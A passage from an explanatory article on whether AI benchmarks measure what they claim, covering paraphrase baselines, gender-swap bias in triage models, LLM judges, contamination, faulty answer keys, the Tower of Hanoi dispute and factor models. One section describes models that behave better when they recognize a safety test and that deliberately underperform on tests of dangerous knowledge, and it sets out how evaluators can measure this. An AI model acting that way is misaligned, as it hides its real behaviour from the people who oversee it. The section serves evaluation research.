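To check whether the method was too strict to find anything, the team swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. Making the patient a year older, which should not matter for this question, had almost no effect on the answers.

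The method also detected a much subtler effect. Two Qwen3 models classified the people in short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 39%. Across 4,472 biographies, this effect was clearly distinguishable from the paraphrase baseline. But the gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

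All the paper's measures detected an effect in these biographies, but only a regression showed which profession the models favored for each gender and by how much. The team coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, then checked whether the two swaps moved the output in opposite directions. Random effects of rewording go both ways, so they tend to cancel out.

Most of the other tests measured only the size of a change, which weakens one of the paper's negative results. On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes decisions about people, none of the 14 demographic changes tested exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yet describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average in Llama 3.1 70B. A test that ignores direction can't distinguish a steady shift of 1, which favors one group, from rewording that raises the log-odds by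 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, which has no average effect.

### Running the same text twice

A repeat-run control is simpler than a paraphrase baseline, but it accounts only for the model's own randomness. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of the MedPerturb questions. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all 12.

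Repeat runs are still essential, as *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows. The study had five models assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The team built 9,346 pairs of case descriptions from hospital records. The two descriptions in a pair differed only in the patient's gender and made-up first name. In a second condition, the team redacted the name, age and gender from both descriptions and replaced gendered pronouns with "they".

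The table shows how often the two descriptions in a pair received different levels. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman's description received the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man's did.

| Model | Different levels, details swapped | Different levels, details redacted | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
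| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews treat redaction as a possible remedy for bias. They conclude that it greatly reduced the changes for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano, made no difference for DeepSeek, and increased them for the other two. However, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical once the name and gender are removed, so any remaining disagreement is run-to-run noise, and the redacted condition works as a repeat-run control. None of the ratios in the redacted condition differs significantly from 1, which fits this reading.

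Young and Matthews also ran 500 of Gemini's unredacted cases twice, on another serving platform, and the answers differed in only two of 499 valid pairs, or 0.4%. Nearly all of Gemini's 11.7% therefore comes from the swap. DeepSeek's answers to identical text differed 11.9% of the time, almost as often as its answers to the swapped pairs. They had decided in advance to treat any rate above 5% as more than random variation, but that threshold is much too low for three of the five models. All five ran at temperature 0, which people often expect to give the same answer every time.

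DeepSeek nevertheless treated men and women differently. When its answers to a swapped pair disagreed, the woman received the less urgent level about 68% of the time, where noise alone would give 50%. For chest pain, the woman received the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The swap changed the direction of the disagreements without making them more frequent, so comparing only the flip rates would have missed the bias.

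The redacted condition is an imperfect control, because a model may be less certain about a case when the patient's age is missing. Nemotron gave inconsistent answers more often on the redacted text than on the swapped pairs, so its noise depends on the text.

To find out which detail mattered, Young and Matthews changed the name and the gender separately for two of the models. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and racial association, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, is close to a harmless rewording. For DeepSeek, this gave a ratio of 1.02, while changing only the gender gave 1.57, so much of the bias seems to come from the gender words. Gemini's results are harder to interpret because each separate change altered more than 18% of its answers, but the two together altered only 11.7%. The separate tests ran on a different platform from the main experiment, which may explain part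 of the gap.

Swapping a detail tests whether the model treats two groups differently, while comparing an original with its redacted version tests whether the model uses the information at all. In their test of DeepSeek, Young and Matthews removed names and gender details from the descriptions but kept the age. They found a ratio of 1.25 and inferred that age accounts for part of the bias. But they compared each redacted description with an original that still stated the gender, so gender could have produced that ratio.

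Redaction can also remove information the task requires. Age is relevant to how urgent a case is, and every model agreed less with the hospital's urgency levels when age was redacted along with name and gender. The drop in weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.014 for Gemini to 0.228 for Nemotron.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

An edit can change many answers without changing the score. Suppose someone rewords the 1,000 logic puzzles, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while another 60 go from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 90%, although the model's success has changed on 12% of the puzzles. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds this pattern when a prompt includes irrelevant context, such as a block of random tokens.

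Tests that add irrelevant context should compare each item with and without it, and count both the answers that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. A drop in accuracy gives only the difference between the two counts. When GSM-Symbolic (2024) added irrelevant remarks to word problems like those in GSM8K, models of that time lost a good deal of accuracy, but those losses are weak evidence about current models.

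*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this instability across eight benchmarks and eight models. The edits included typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, irrelevant personas and paraphrases. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the examined edits kept all the crucial information.

The team divided the variance in correctness into one part from items that are consistently easy or hard for a model and another from items that switch between right and wrong from one version to the next. They call the second part prompt variance, and an item that the model answers correctly in a share p of the versions adds p(1 − p) to it. Like the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for agents, prompt variance distinguishes a model that always solves the same items from one with the same accuracy that solves different items each time.

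Prompt variance made up roughly half of the total for most of the six open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, Romanou and colleagues call their prompt variance an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so it includes run-to-run noise. The DeepSeek and Nemotron results in *EQUITRIAGE* suggest that this noise can be large for some models.

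Accuracy often fell too. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, edits to individual words lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Adding characters at the beginning or end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points. These figures use the most damaging edit of each type on each benchmark, so a typical edit would lower accuracy less. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but a small net loss could hide many changed answers. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

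A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes probably involved models with nearly equal scores, which could also have swapped places in a rerun of the original benchmark.

### Answers that ought to change

A program that always answers B would pass every stability test, because its answer doesn't change with typos, irrelevant context, a patient's gender or even the question. A valid test of a capability therefore needs to check both that answers stay the same when an edit preserves what the test measures and that they change when an edit changes the correct answer.

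Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested both sides with 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for job interview practice. In one experiment, they had a model reverse a key word in each problem, such as changing "max" to "min", and then reverse further words, for up to ten steps. They ran the tested models' programs against the tests for the original problem. A program that passed had solved the original problem and ignored the change.

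With the original function name left in place, 46% of the programs still passed. The other 54% count as having adapted, but that overstates how often the models responded to the change, because 8% to 15% of programs failed even on the unedited problems. Of the programs that would otherwise have passed, the reversals changed the outcome for only 46% to 50%, and some of those may have failed the new task as well.

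The function name probably led some models to solve the original problem. If a function is called "maxProfit" and the description asks for a minimum, the prompt is contradictory, and solving the original problem is defensible. When the team replaced the name with a neutral one, the share that still passed fell to 34%.

In another experiment, they deleted a tenth of the words at a time. With the function name intact, about 85% of the programs still passed after ten steps. The paper gives the deleted share as 90%, but its methods section describes removing a tenth of the remaining words at each step, which would delete only about 65% in total. Either way, the models often solved problems that the text no longer fully described. They may have memorized these public problems or inferred them from the name. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

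The two-sided requirement works only where people agree on the edited problem's right answer. In a third experiment, Ismailov and Asanova replaced ordinary words with technical ones. One problem is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is a run of "non-space characters". When they changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound), every model still wrote the original program. That might be a failure to notice the change or a sensible guess that the user had chosen the wrong word.

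### When a model does the grading

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply the two-sided requirement to LLM judges. If J(x) is a judge's verdict on a text x, and T is an edit, a valid judge has to satisfy

J(x) = J(Tx) when T preserves the correct verdict, and

J(x) ≠ J(Tx) when T changes it.

Invariance, S, is the share of edits of the first kind after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of edits of the second kind after which the verdict changes. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

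One study tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more forceful, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the format, the tone or the order of the clauses.

A judge that reacts to small differences will score higher on sensitivity and lower on invariance. To compare the judges fairly, the team asked each one for a graded score and set its cutoff so that S was at least 0.90. Average invariance was 0.945, and average sensitivity was 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two out of three changes that should have altered their verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might detect more changes.

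The judges detected broader claims more often than more forceful ones (0.383 against 0.262). Strengthening a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", changed 44.5% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge changed 21.0%. A judge that misses deleted hedges would often give an overconfident answer the same grade as a suitably cautious one.

Three people judged which edits changed a claim, so that the experiment didn't depend on another model's opinion. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, but the team could use only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. Padding a sentence without changing its meaning was especially hard, because the model that wrote the edits often inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch, annotators judged by majority vote that 67.4% of the padded sentences had changed the claim. Paraphrases used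 as a baseline may also change the meaning if nobody checks them.

Researchers more often validate a judge by measuring how well it agrees with existing labels, many of them from people. Chen and colleagues tested how much agreement a program could reach using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public benchmarks that ask which of two answers is better, the program matched between 54.7% and 67.4% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the human votes in MT-Bench.

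RewardBench was designed to stop models from succeeding by preferring longer answers, and the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs. People may have good reasons for preferring certain lengths or formats, which better answers may tend to share. But a judge that matches two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes has done no better than a program that can't check whether an answer is true.

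## Right and wrong answers with causes outside the capability

A model can pick the right option because it has memorized the item, or lose a point because the answer key is wrong. A model capable of solving a puzzle can still fail because the solution is too long to write out. A model can also behave better than usual because it detects that it is being tested. Rewording a question or deleting words from it often won't reveal these causes, so they need separate checks.

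### Remembering the item

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs that models had memorized MMLU. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, on 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each question, they hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden text.

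Someone who knows anatomy can work out the correct answer to an anatomy question, but not which three wrong answers its writer chose. A model that reproduces one of those wrong answers word for word has therefore probably seen the question before.

On average, the models restored 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. In 45.8% of cases, at least half of the words matched. The paper's headline figure is 72.5%, but this also counts questions in which a model only filled in a masked word, which can often be guessed from the context.

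Some wrong options are also easy to guess. If a question asks whether two statements are true, and three of the options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, false", the fourth can only be "false, true". Half matches are even easier to get by guessing. A model that writes "the aortic valve" when the hidden option is "the mitral valve" has matched two words out of three. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance level for half matches at about 5%, but they didn't run the test on questions that the models could not have seen. If models got half matches on 40% of new questions in the same style, 45.8% would be weak evidence of exposure.

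DeepSeek-R1 never restored an option or a masked word exactly, yet it had half matches in 76.6% of cases, more than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the meaning of the items without their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program misread its replies. R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, and if the program compared all of that text with the hidden option, exact matches would be impossible and half matches easy. R1 also scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the program often missed its answers. The other models average 17.0% for exact matches and 39.7% for half matches.

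The same paper reports a web search that found both the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of the questions. It estimates that contamination raised accuracy by about four points. The authors calculated this gain, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

In another test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions to describe important names and terms instead of stating them. A question about Lincoln, for example, would refer to the sixteenth US president. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points in the paper's results by model but by 11.5 in its results by subject, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Memory could explain such a drop, but the new questions also require the model to work out who or what each description refers to.

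Even if a model has seen an item, its correct answer may not come from memory. *BenchMarker* searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and compared ten models' accuracy on the items it found with their accuracy on the rest. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the others, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was slightly lower on the items found online. Leaving those items out didn't change the models' ranking. The search agreed with human annotators on only 71% of items, mostly because it missed pages that people found by hand.

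An outsider can learn more from the hidden-option test by running it on both the benchmark's items and new items written in the same style after the model's release. If a model restores 17% of the hidden options in the benchmark and 4% in the new items, the gap is good evidence of exposure to the benchmark. If the two sets are equally difficult, comparing the model's accuracy on them then shows whether exposure raised the score.

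### Faulty questions and answer keys

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 logic puzzles have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that solved every puzzle would score 95%. A model that scored 98% would have matched the answer key on at least 30 of the faulty puzzles, most likely because it had memorized the key.

Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' results to decide which items experts should check first. An item may be faulty if the models that do best on the rest of the benchmark tend to fail it while weaker models pass it.

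The method starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. Suppose this score contains everything that the answers reveal about the model's ability, and that answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed. It then follows mathematically that the chance of model i answering item j correctly is

P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. More ability raises the chance of success on every item, so no two items should be negatively correlated across models. Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average correlation with all the others and flagged the items with the lowest averages.

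They did this for nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then reviewed 50 flagged items per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%).

How impressive this is depends on how common faults are. An earlier revision of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key, so 50 questions picked at random would include about four. But when reviewers also counted grading faults, they judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, and at that rate a random 50 would include about 15.

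About 28 of those 30 were grading faults. In one problem, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimal places. Such faults can greatly change a model's rank when most models score near the top. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second after it.

Other faults were in the items themselves. Some medical questions referred to a photograph that wasn't included. In a Thai exam question about how many nouns a passage contains, the correct option read three instead of seven, probably because text-recognition software had confused two similar Thai numerals.

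The assumption that one ability underlies all the scores is the method's main weakness. If a benchmark draws on several abilities, the covariance of items j and k has approximately the same sign as

λⱼᵀΣλₖ,

where λⱼ and λₖ list how strongly each item depends on each ability, and Σ describes how the abilities vary together across models. This can be negative for two perfectly good items. A safety benchmark might include some requests that a model should refuse and others that it should help with. Models that refuse too readily would do well on the first kind and badly on the second, and the method could flag sound items of either kind.

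A correlation-based check can also miss serious faults. If a wrong key makes every model fail an item, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. Models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes, which hides other problems. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

*BenchMarker* looks for faults in the text instead. Language models check each question against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as having only one correct answer and making the wrong answers plausible. Every HellaSwag item in the sample broke at least two rules. Averaged over the benchmarks, models scored 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the rest. The badly written items may also have been harder in other ways, so bad writing may not account for the whole nine-point gap.

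When the team removed those items, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first among ten models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The top models had been within about a point of each other, but removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less.

Repairs can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* estimates that 22% of items in MMLU-Pro, the ten-option revision of MMLU, have a correct option marked wrong, up from 10% in MMLU. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the key says "zero", but a language model had added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. When models rewrote TruthfulQA questions using *BenchMarker*'s feedback on their flaws, 56% to 68% of the new versions contained an error that the original didn't have.

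### Publishing results item by item

An outsider using Truong and colleagues' method needs to know which items each of several dozen models got right, but benchmark reports usually give only totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that evaluators should publish results for each item.

One analysis of published results for 66 models on 567 MMLU items correlated success on each item with the score on all the other items. One item had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones very well. On two others, models that did well on the rest of the benchmark tended to do worse than weaker ones. These two items need checking, although the data don't show what is wrong with them.

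bAbI task 15 tests basic deduction. In one item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues grouped 1,000 items by which models got them right, and the groups largely corresponded to the animal in the answer key. Models seem to differ in which animals they tend to name. A model that favors "wolf" will do well on items where the answer is a wolf, however good it is at deduction, and its total score doesn't distinguish this preference from deductive ability.

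Some researchers object that publishing test items makes contamination worse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the data, and that open results help others detect contamination. For some purposes, a developer could keep the questions private and publish only a table of right and wrong answers, which is all that Truong and colleagues' correlations require. Experts would still need access to the flagged questions to find the fault.

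Jiang, Zhang and colleagues have also started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks and over eight million responses and scores. If a benchmark isn't in such a collection, a user can run a few strong models from different developers and check the items where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Models can share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Reading some of the replies marked wrong will also reveal grading faults like the one with "$7.00".

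### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

A model that loses a point for writing "$7.00" can do the sum but hasn't written the answer in a form the grader accepts. Prompt format can matter just as much. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites studies, mostly of older models, in which changes such as extra spaces or different punctuation moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

A dispute in 2025 was about this distinction. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and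 one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. One of its two main objections is that the longest solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models also stopped before they reached the limit. One wrote that the pattern continues, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

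The other objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and counted the models' failure to solve them against their scores.

According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant the reply as a joke and said it was full of errors. Its objection about River Crossing is still correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs when they revised their paper. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

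Shojaee et al. maintain that their main findings stand. In Tower of Hanoi, most models failed at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, as Lawsen also acknowledges. The first illegal move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that merely stopped writing would not have made an illegal move. In River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

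Part of the collapse may still come from the scoring rule. If a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a flawless solution falls steeply as the solution gets longer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
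| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% | about 0% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would seem to collapse between five and ten disks, even though its skill at choosing a move stays the same. This can't fully explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, because it was almost perfect with five disks, which requires an error rate well below 1%. Its error rate probably rose as the puzzles grew.

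Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that random word choice causes the failures, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. It still failed at eight disks, so random word choice is not the main cause. However, a model can still make mistakes without this randomness, and they would accumulate in the same way.

Results from both sides suggest that the models had difficulty carrying out the solution method rather than finding it. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials for a precise result. Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. The two sides disagree about whether carrying out the method is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to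 a student who wants software to do the integrals in a math exam. They also point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

### Later tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit as a possible cause by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous moves reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials per size. They conclude that output length is not the main obstacle. However, one illegal move still made a whole trial fail, so their test doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors.

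They also repeated River Crossing with solvable puzzles only. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The large puzzles are easier because a four-person boat holds two pairs, so one pair can ferry the others across one at a time without separating anyone from their own agent. The model only has to repeat the same two crossings. Five pairs in a three-person boat allow very few solutions, and finding one takes planning. Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so that early failure doesn't apply to all reasoning models.

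*LEAD* (2026) requires the model to write both its next move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. A list of moves alone may not show which error occurred. In one condition, the model gets only the current position and makes a single move. An outsider can use the same approach to estimate a model's accuracy per move and compare its results on long puzzles with those in the table.

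Changing the system around the model can also reduce errors over long sequences. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system based on language models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system must average fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.5 million steps. Because the whole system produced this result, it doesn't show that a single model could write out the solution in one reply.

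*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the original approach to nine kinds of puzzle and again reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. The models it lists include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, both from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which such models failed are not evidence about the strongest current models.

Before interpreting a failure as a missing ability, a user should confirm that the task has a solution, that the answer fits within the output limit, and that the instructions match the scoring. Lawsen gives an example of mismatched instructions and scoring in Blocks World, another of the Apple puzzles. The prompt required a solution with the fewest moves, but the program accepted any valid solution, which is much easier to find. A model that followed the instructions could put effort into a requirement that earned no points.

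If a model still fails, the user can ask for the same thing in another form, such as one move at a time. Success would show that the model has at least part of the ability. But a different form can also test a different ability, as the dispute over programs shows, so anyone making a claim about the model has to specify which ability they mean. Someone who needs a correct list of 1,023 moves can reasonably count an incomplete list as a failure, even if the model succeeds in another form.

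### When a model recognizes the test

Safety tests often measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it hides a mistake from its user. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer in the results than it is in ordinary use.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 simulated office tasks and hides a mistake in ten of them, a rate of 1%. It recognized 800 of the tasks as tests and behaved well in all of those, so all ten cases come from the other 200, where the rate is 5%. If real work rarely looks like a test, 5% is the better estimate. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 1% without moving the estimate toward 5%. If the model had recognized all 1,000 tasks as tests, the results would be almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

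Even the 5% is uncertain, because the tasks that a model recognizes may also differ from the others in other ways. An artificial task might be easier to recognize and also give the model less reason to hide a mistake. Recognition can distort capability scores too, for example if a model recognizes a test of dangerous knowledge and deliberately does badly on it.

Recognition also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a new model scores about the same as its predecessor on a set of safety tests but more often shows signs of recognizing that it is being tested. The new model may behave the same as its predecessor, or it may behave worse in situations that don't look like tests. Signs of recognition alone are not enough to tell which, since a model can recognize a test and still act as it would otherwise.

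To measure the effect, a researcher has to vary how much a task looks like a test while keeping the model's choice the same. One version might use an invented company, a tidy set of files and an obvious temptation, while the other has the clutter of real work. Someone without access to the model's internals can run both versions many times and compare how often the model misbehaves. The comparison needs a paraphrase baseline, as it does when varying a patient's gender.

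A large difference between the versions would be evidence that recognition matters. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both versions or neither. If the provider shows the model's written reasoning, any mention of a test there can help, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. A company that already uses the model can avoid part of the problem by examining records of the model's real work, where there is no test to recognize.

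## Whether scores agree with other tests and predict results in use

Researchers need evidence from outside a benchmark to show that it measures reasoning, even after they have cleared it of shortcuts, memorized answers and faulty items. Its scores should agree with scores on other reasoning tests, and models that score well should do better when people use them for work that requires reasoning.

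### Three tests in a table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking tests with a table of correlations that covers more than one trait and more than one testing method. Two multiple-choice reasoning tests could agree because both measure reasoning or because both are multiple choice, so it helps to include a reasoning test in another format and a multiple-choice test of something else.

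Suppose a researcher gives many models multiple-choice logic puzzles, deduction problems with written answers, and a multiple-choice spelling test. The correlations below are invented. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which here means each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Logic puzzles | Deduction problems | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (multiple choice) | (0.90) | | |
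| Deduction problems (written answers) | 0.72 | (0.85) | |
| Spelling (multiple choice) | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.90) |

The correlation of 0.72 between the reasoning tests is convergent evidence, and the different formats make it more convincing. Neither test is perfectly reliable, so even if both measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate only about √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.87. The observed 0.72 should be compared with that maximum rather than with 1. The low correlations with spelling are discriminant evidence. Spelling correlates more with the puzzles than with the deduction problems, perhaps because the spelling test and the puzzles are both multiple-choice.

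If the puzzle scores had instead correlated at 0.72 with the multiple-choice spelling test and at 0.35 with the reasoning test in another format, the researcher would have to suspect that they mostly reflect skill at multiple choice.

### What a factor is

With twenty tests there are 190 correlations, too many to judge by eye. Researchers usually summarize them with a latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

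x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one language model's test scores, f is a shorter list of factor scores, L contains the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. A factor is an unobserved quantity used to account for scores that rise and fall together. If one factor has a loading of 0.9 on the logic puzzles and 0.8 on the deduction problems, and nothing else connects the two tests, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

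The calculation produces loadings, but researchers have to name the factors themselves. A researcher who sees high loadings on both reasoning tests may call the factor "reasoning", but anything else that raises both scores would produce the same loadings.

Kearns describes two earlier attempts to find such factors in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the results of 29 models and named them language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension explained the most variance and correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort benchmark tasks by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, but could not get an acceptable fit. Instead, they found a general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that loaded heavily on every task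 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

### Capability or size?

Kearns suspects that these dominant factors are mostly proxies for model size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so size alone can make unrelated tests correlate. The equation x = Lf + e has no term for size, so a procedure that extracts what the scores have in common will tend to return size as if it were a capability.

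The invented table shows how much this could matter. Suppose the logarithm of size correlates 0.8 with each reasoning test and 0.3 with spelling. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the reasoning tests is then only

(0.72 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.22,

and a similar calculation gives 0.19 for the puzzles and spelling. Almost nothing is left of the evidence that the two reasoning tests share something that the spelling test lacks.

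If larger models really do reason better, adjusting for size removes real differences in reasoning along with everything else that comes with size. A lower correlation after the adjustment therefore doesn't prove that the tests fail to measure reasoning. Similarly, two good reasoning tests given to schoolchildren of mixed ages will agree less once a researcher adjusts for age, even though older children do reason better. The adjusted correlation is still useful to someone choosing between two models of similar size, because it measures how well the tests agree when size is held constant.

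Scaling laws are equations that predict a model's performance from its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced these inputs with a few capability scores, which they extracted from benchmark results by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that vary most across models.

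Principal component analysis has no equivalent of the error term e, so if an unusual answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, the method treats the drop as a difference in capability. Kearns expects such capability scores to overfit the benchmarks they came from and to predict new ones less well. The first component also tends to follow model size, as the dominant factor does.

### The structured capabilities model

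Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, takes size from the scaling laws and measurement error from the factor models. In simplified form, it has two equations:

f = w log n + ε

x = Lf + e

The first equation makes a model's capabilities depend on its number of parameters n, with weights w. The term ε allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. The second equation is the ordinary factor model, which has a separate error term for each test. Kearns also converts each accuracy b to log[(b − c)/(1 − b)], where c is the chance level, because accuracy tends to rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow.

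Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open-weight models. The results covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size, so size explains some of the agreement between subtasks, but far from all of it.

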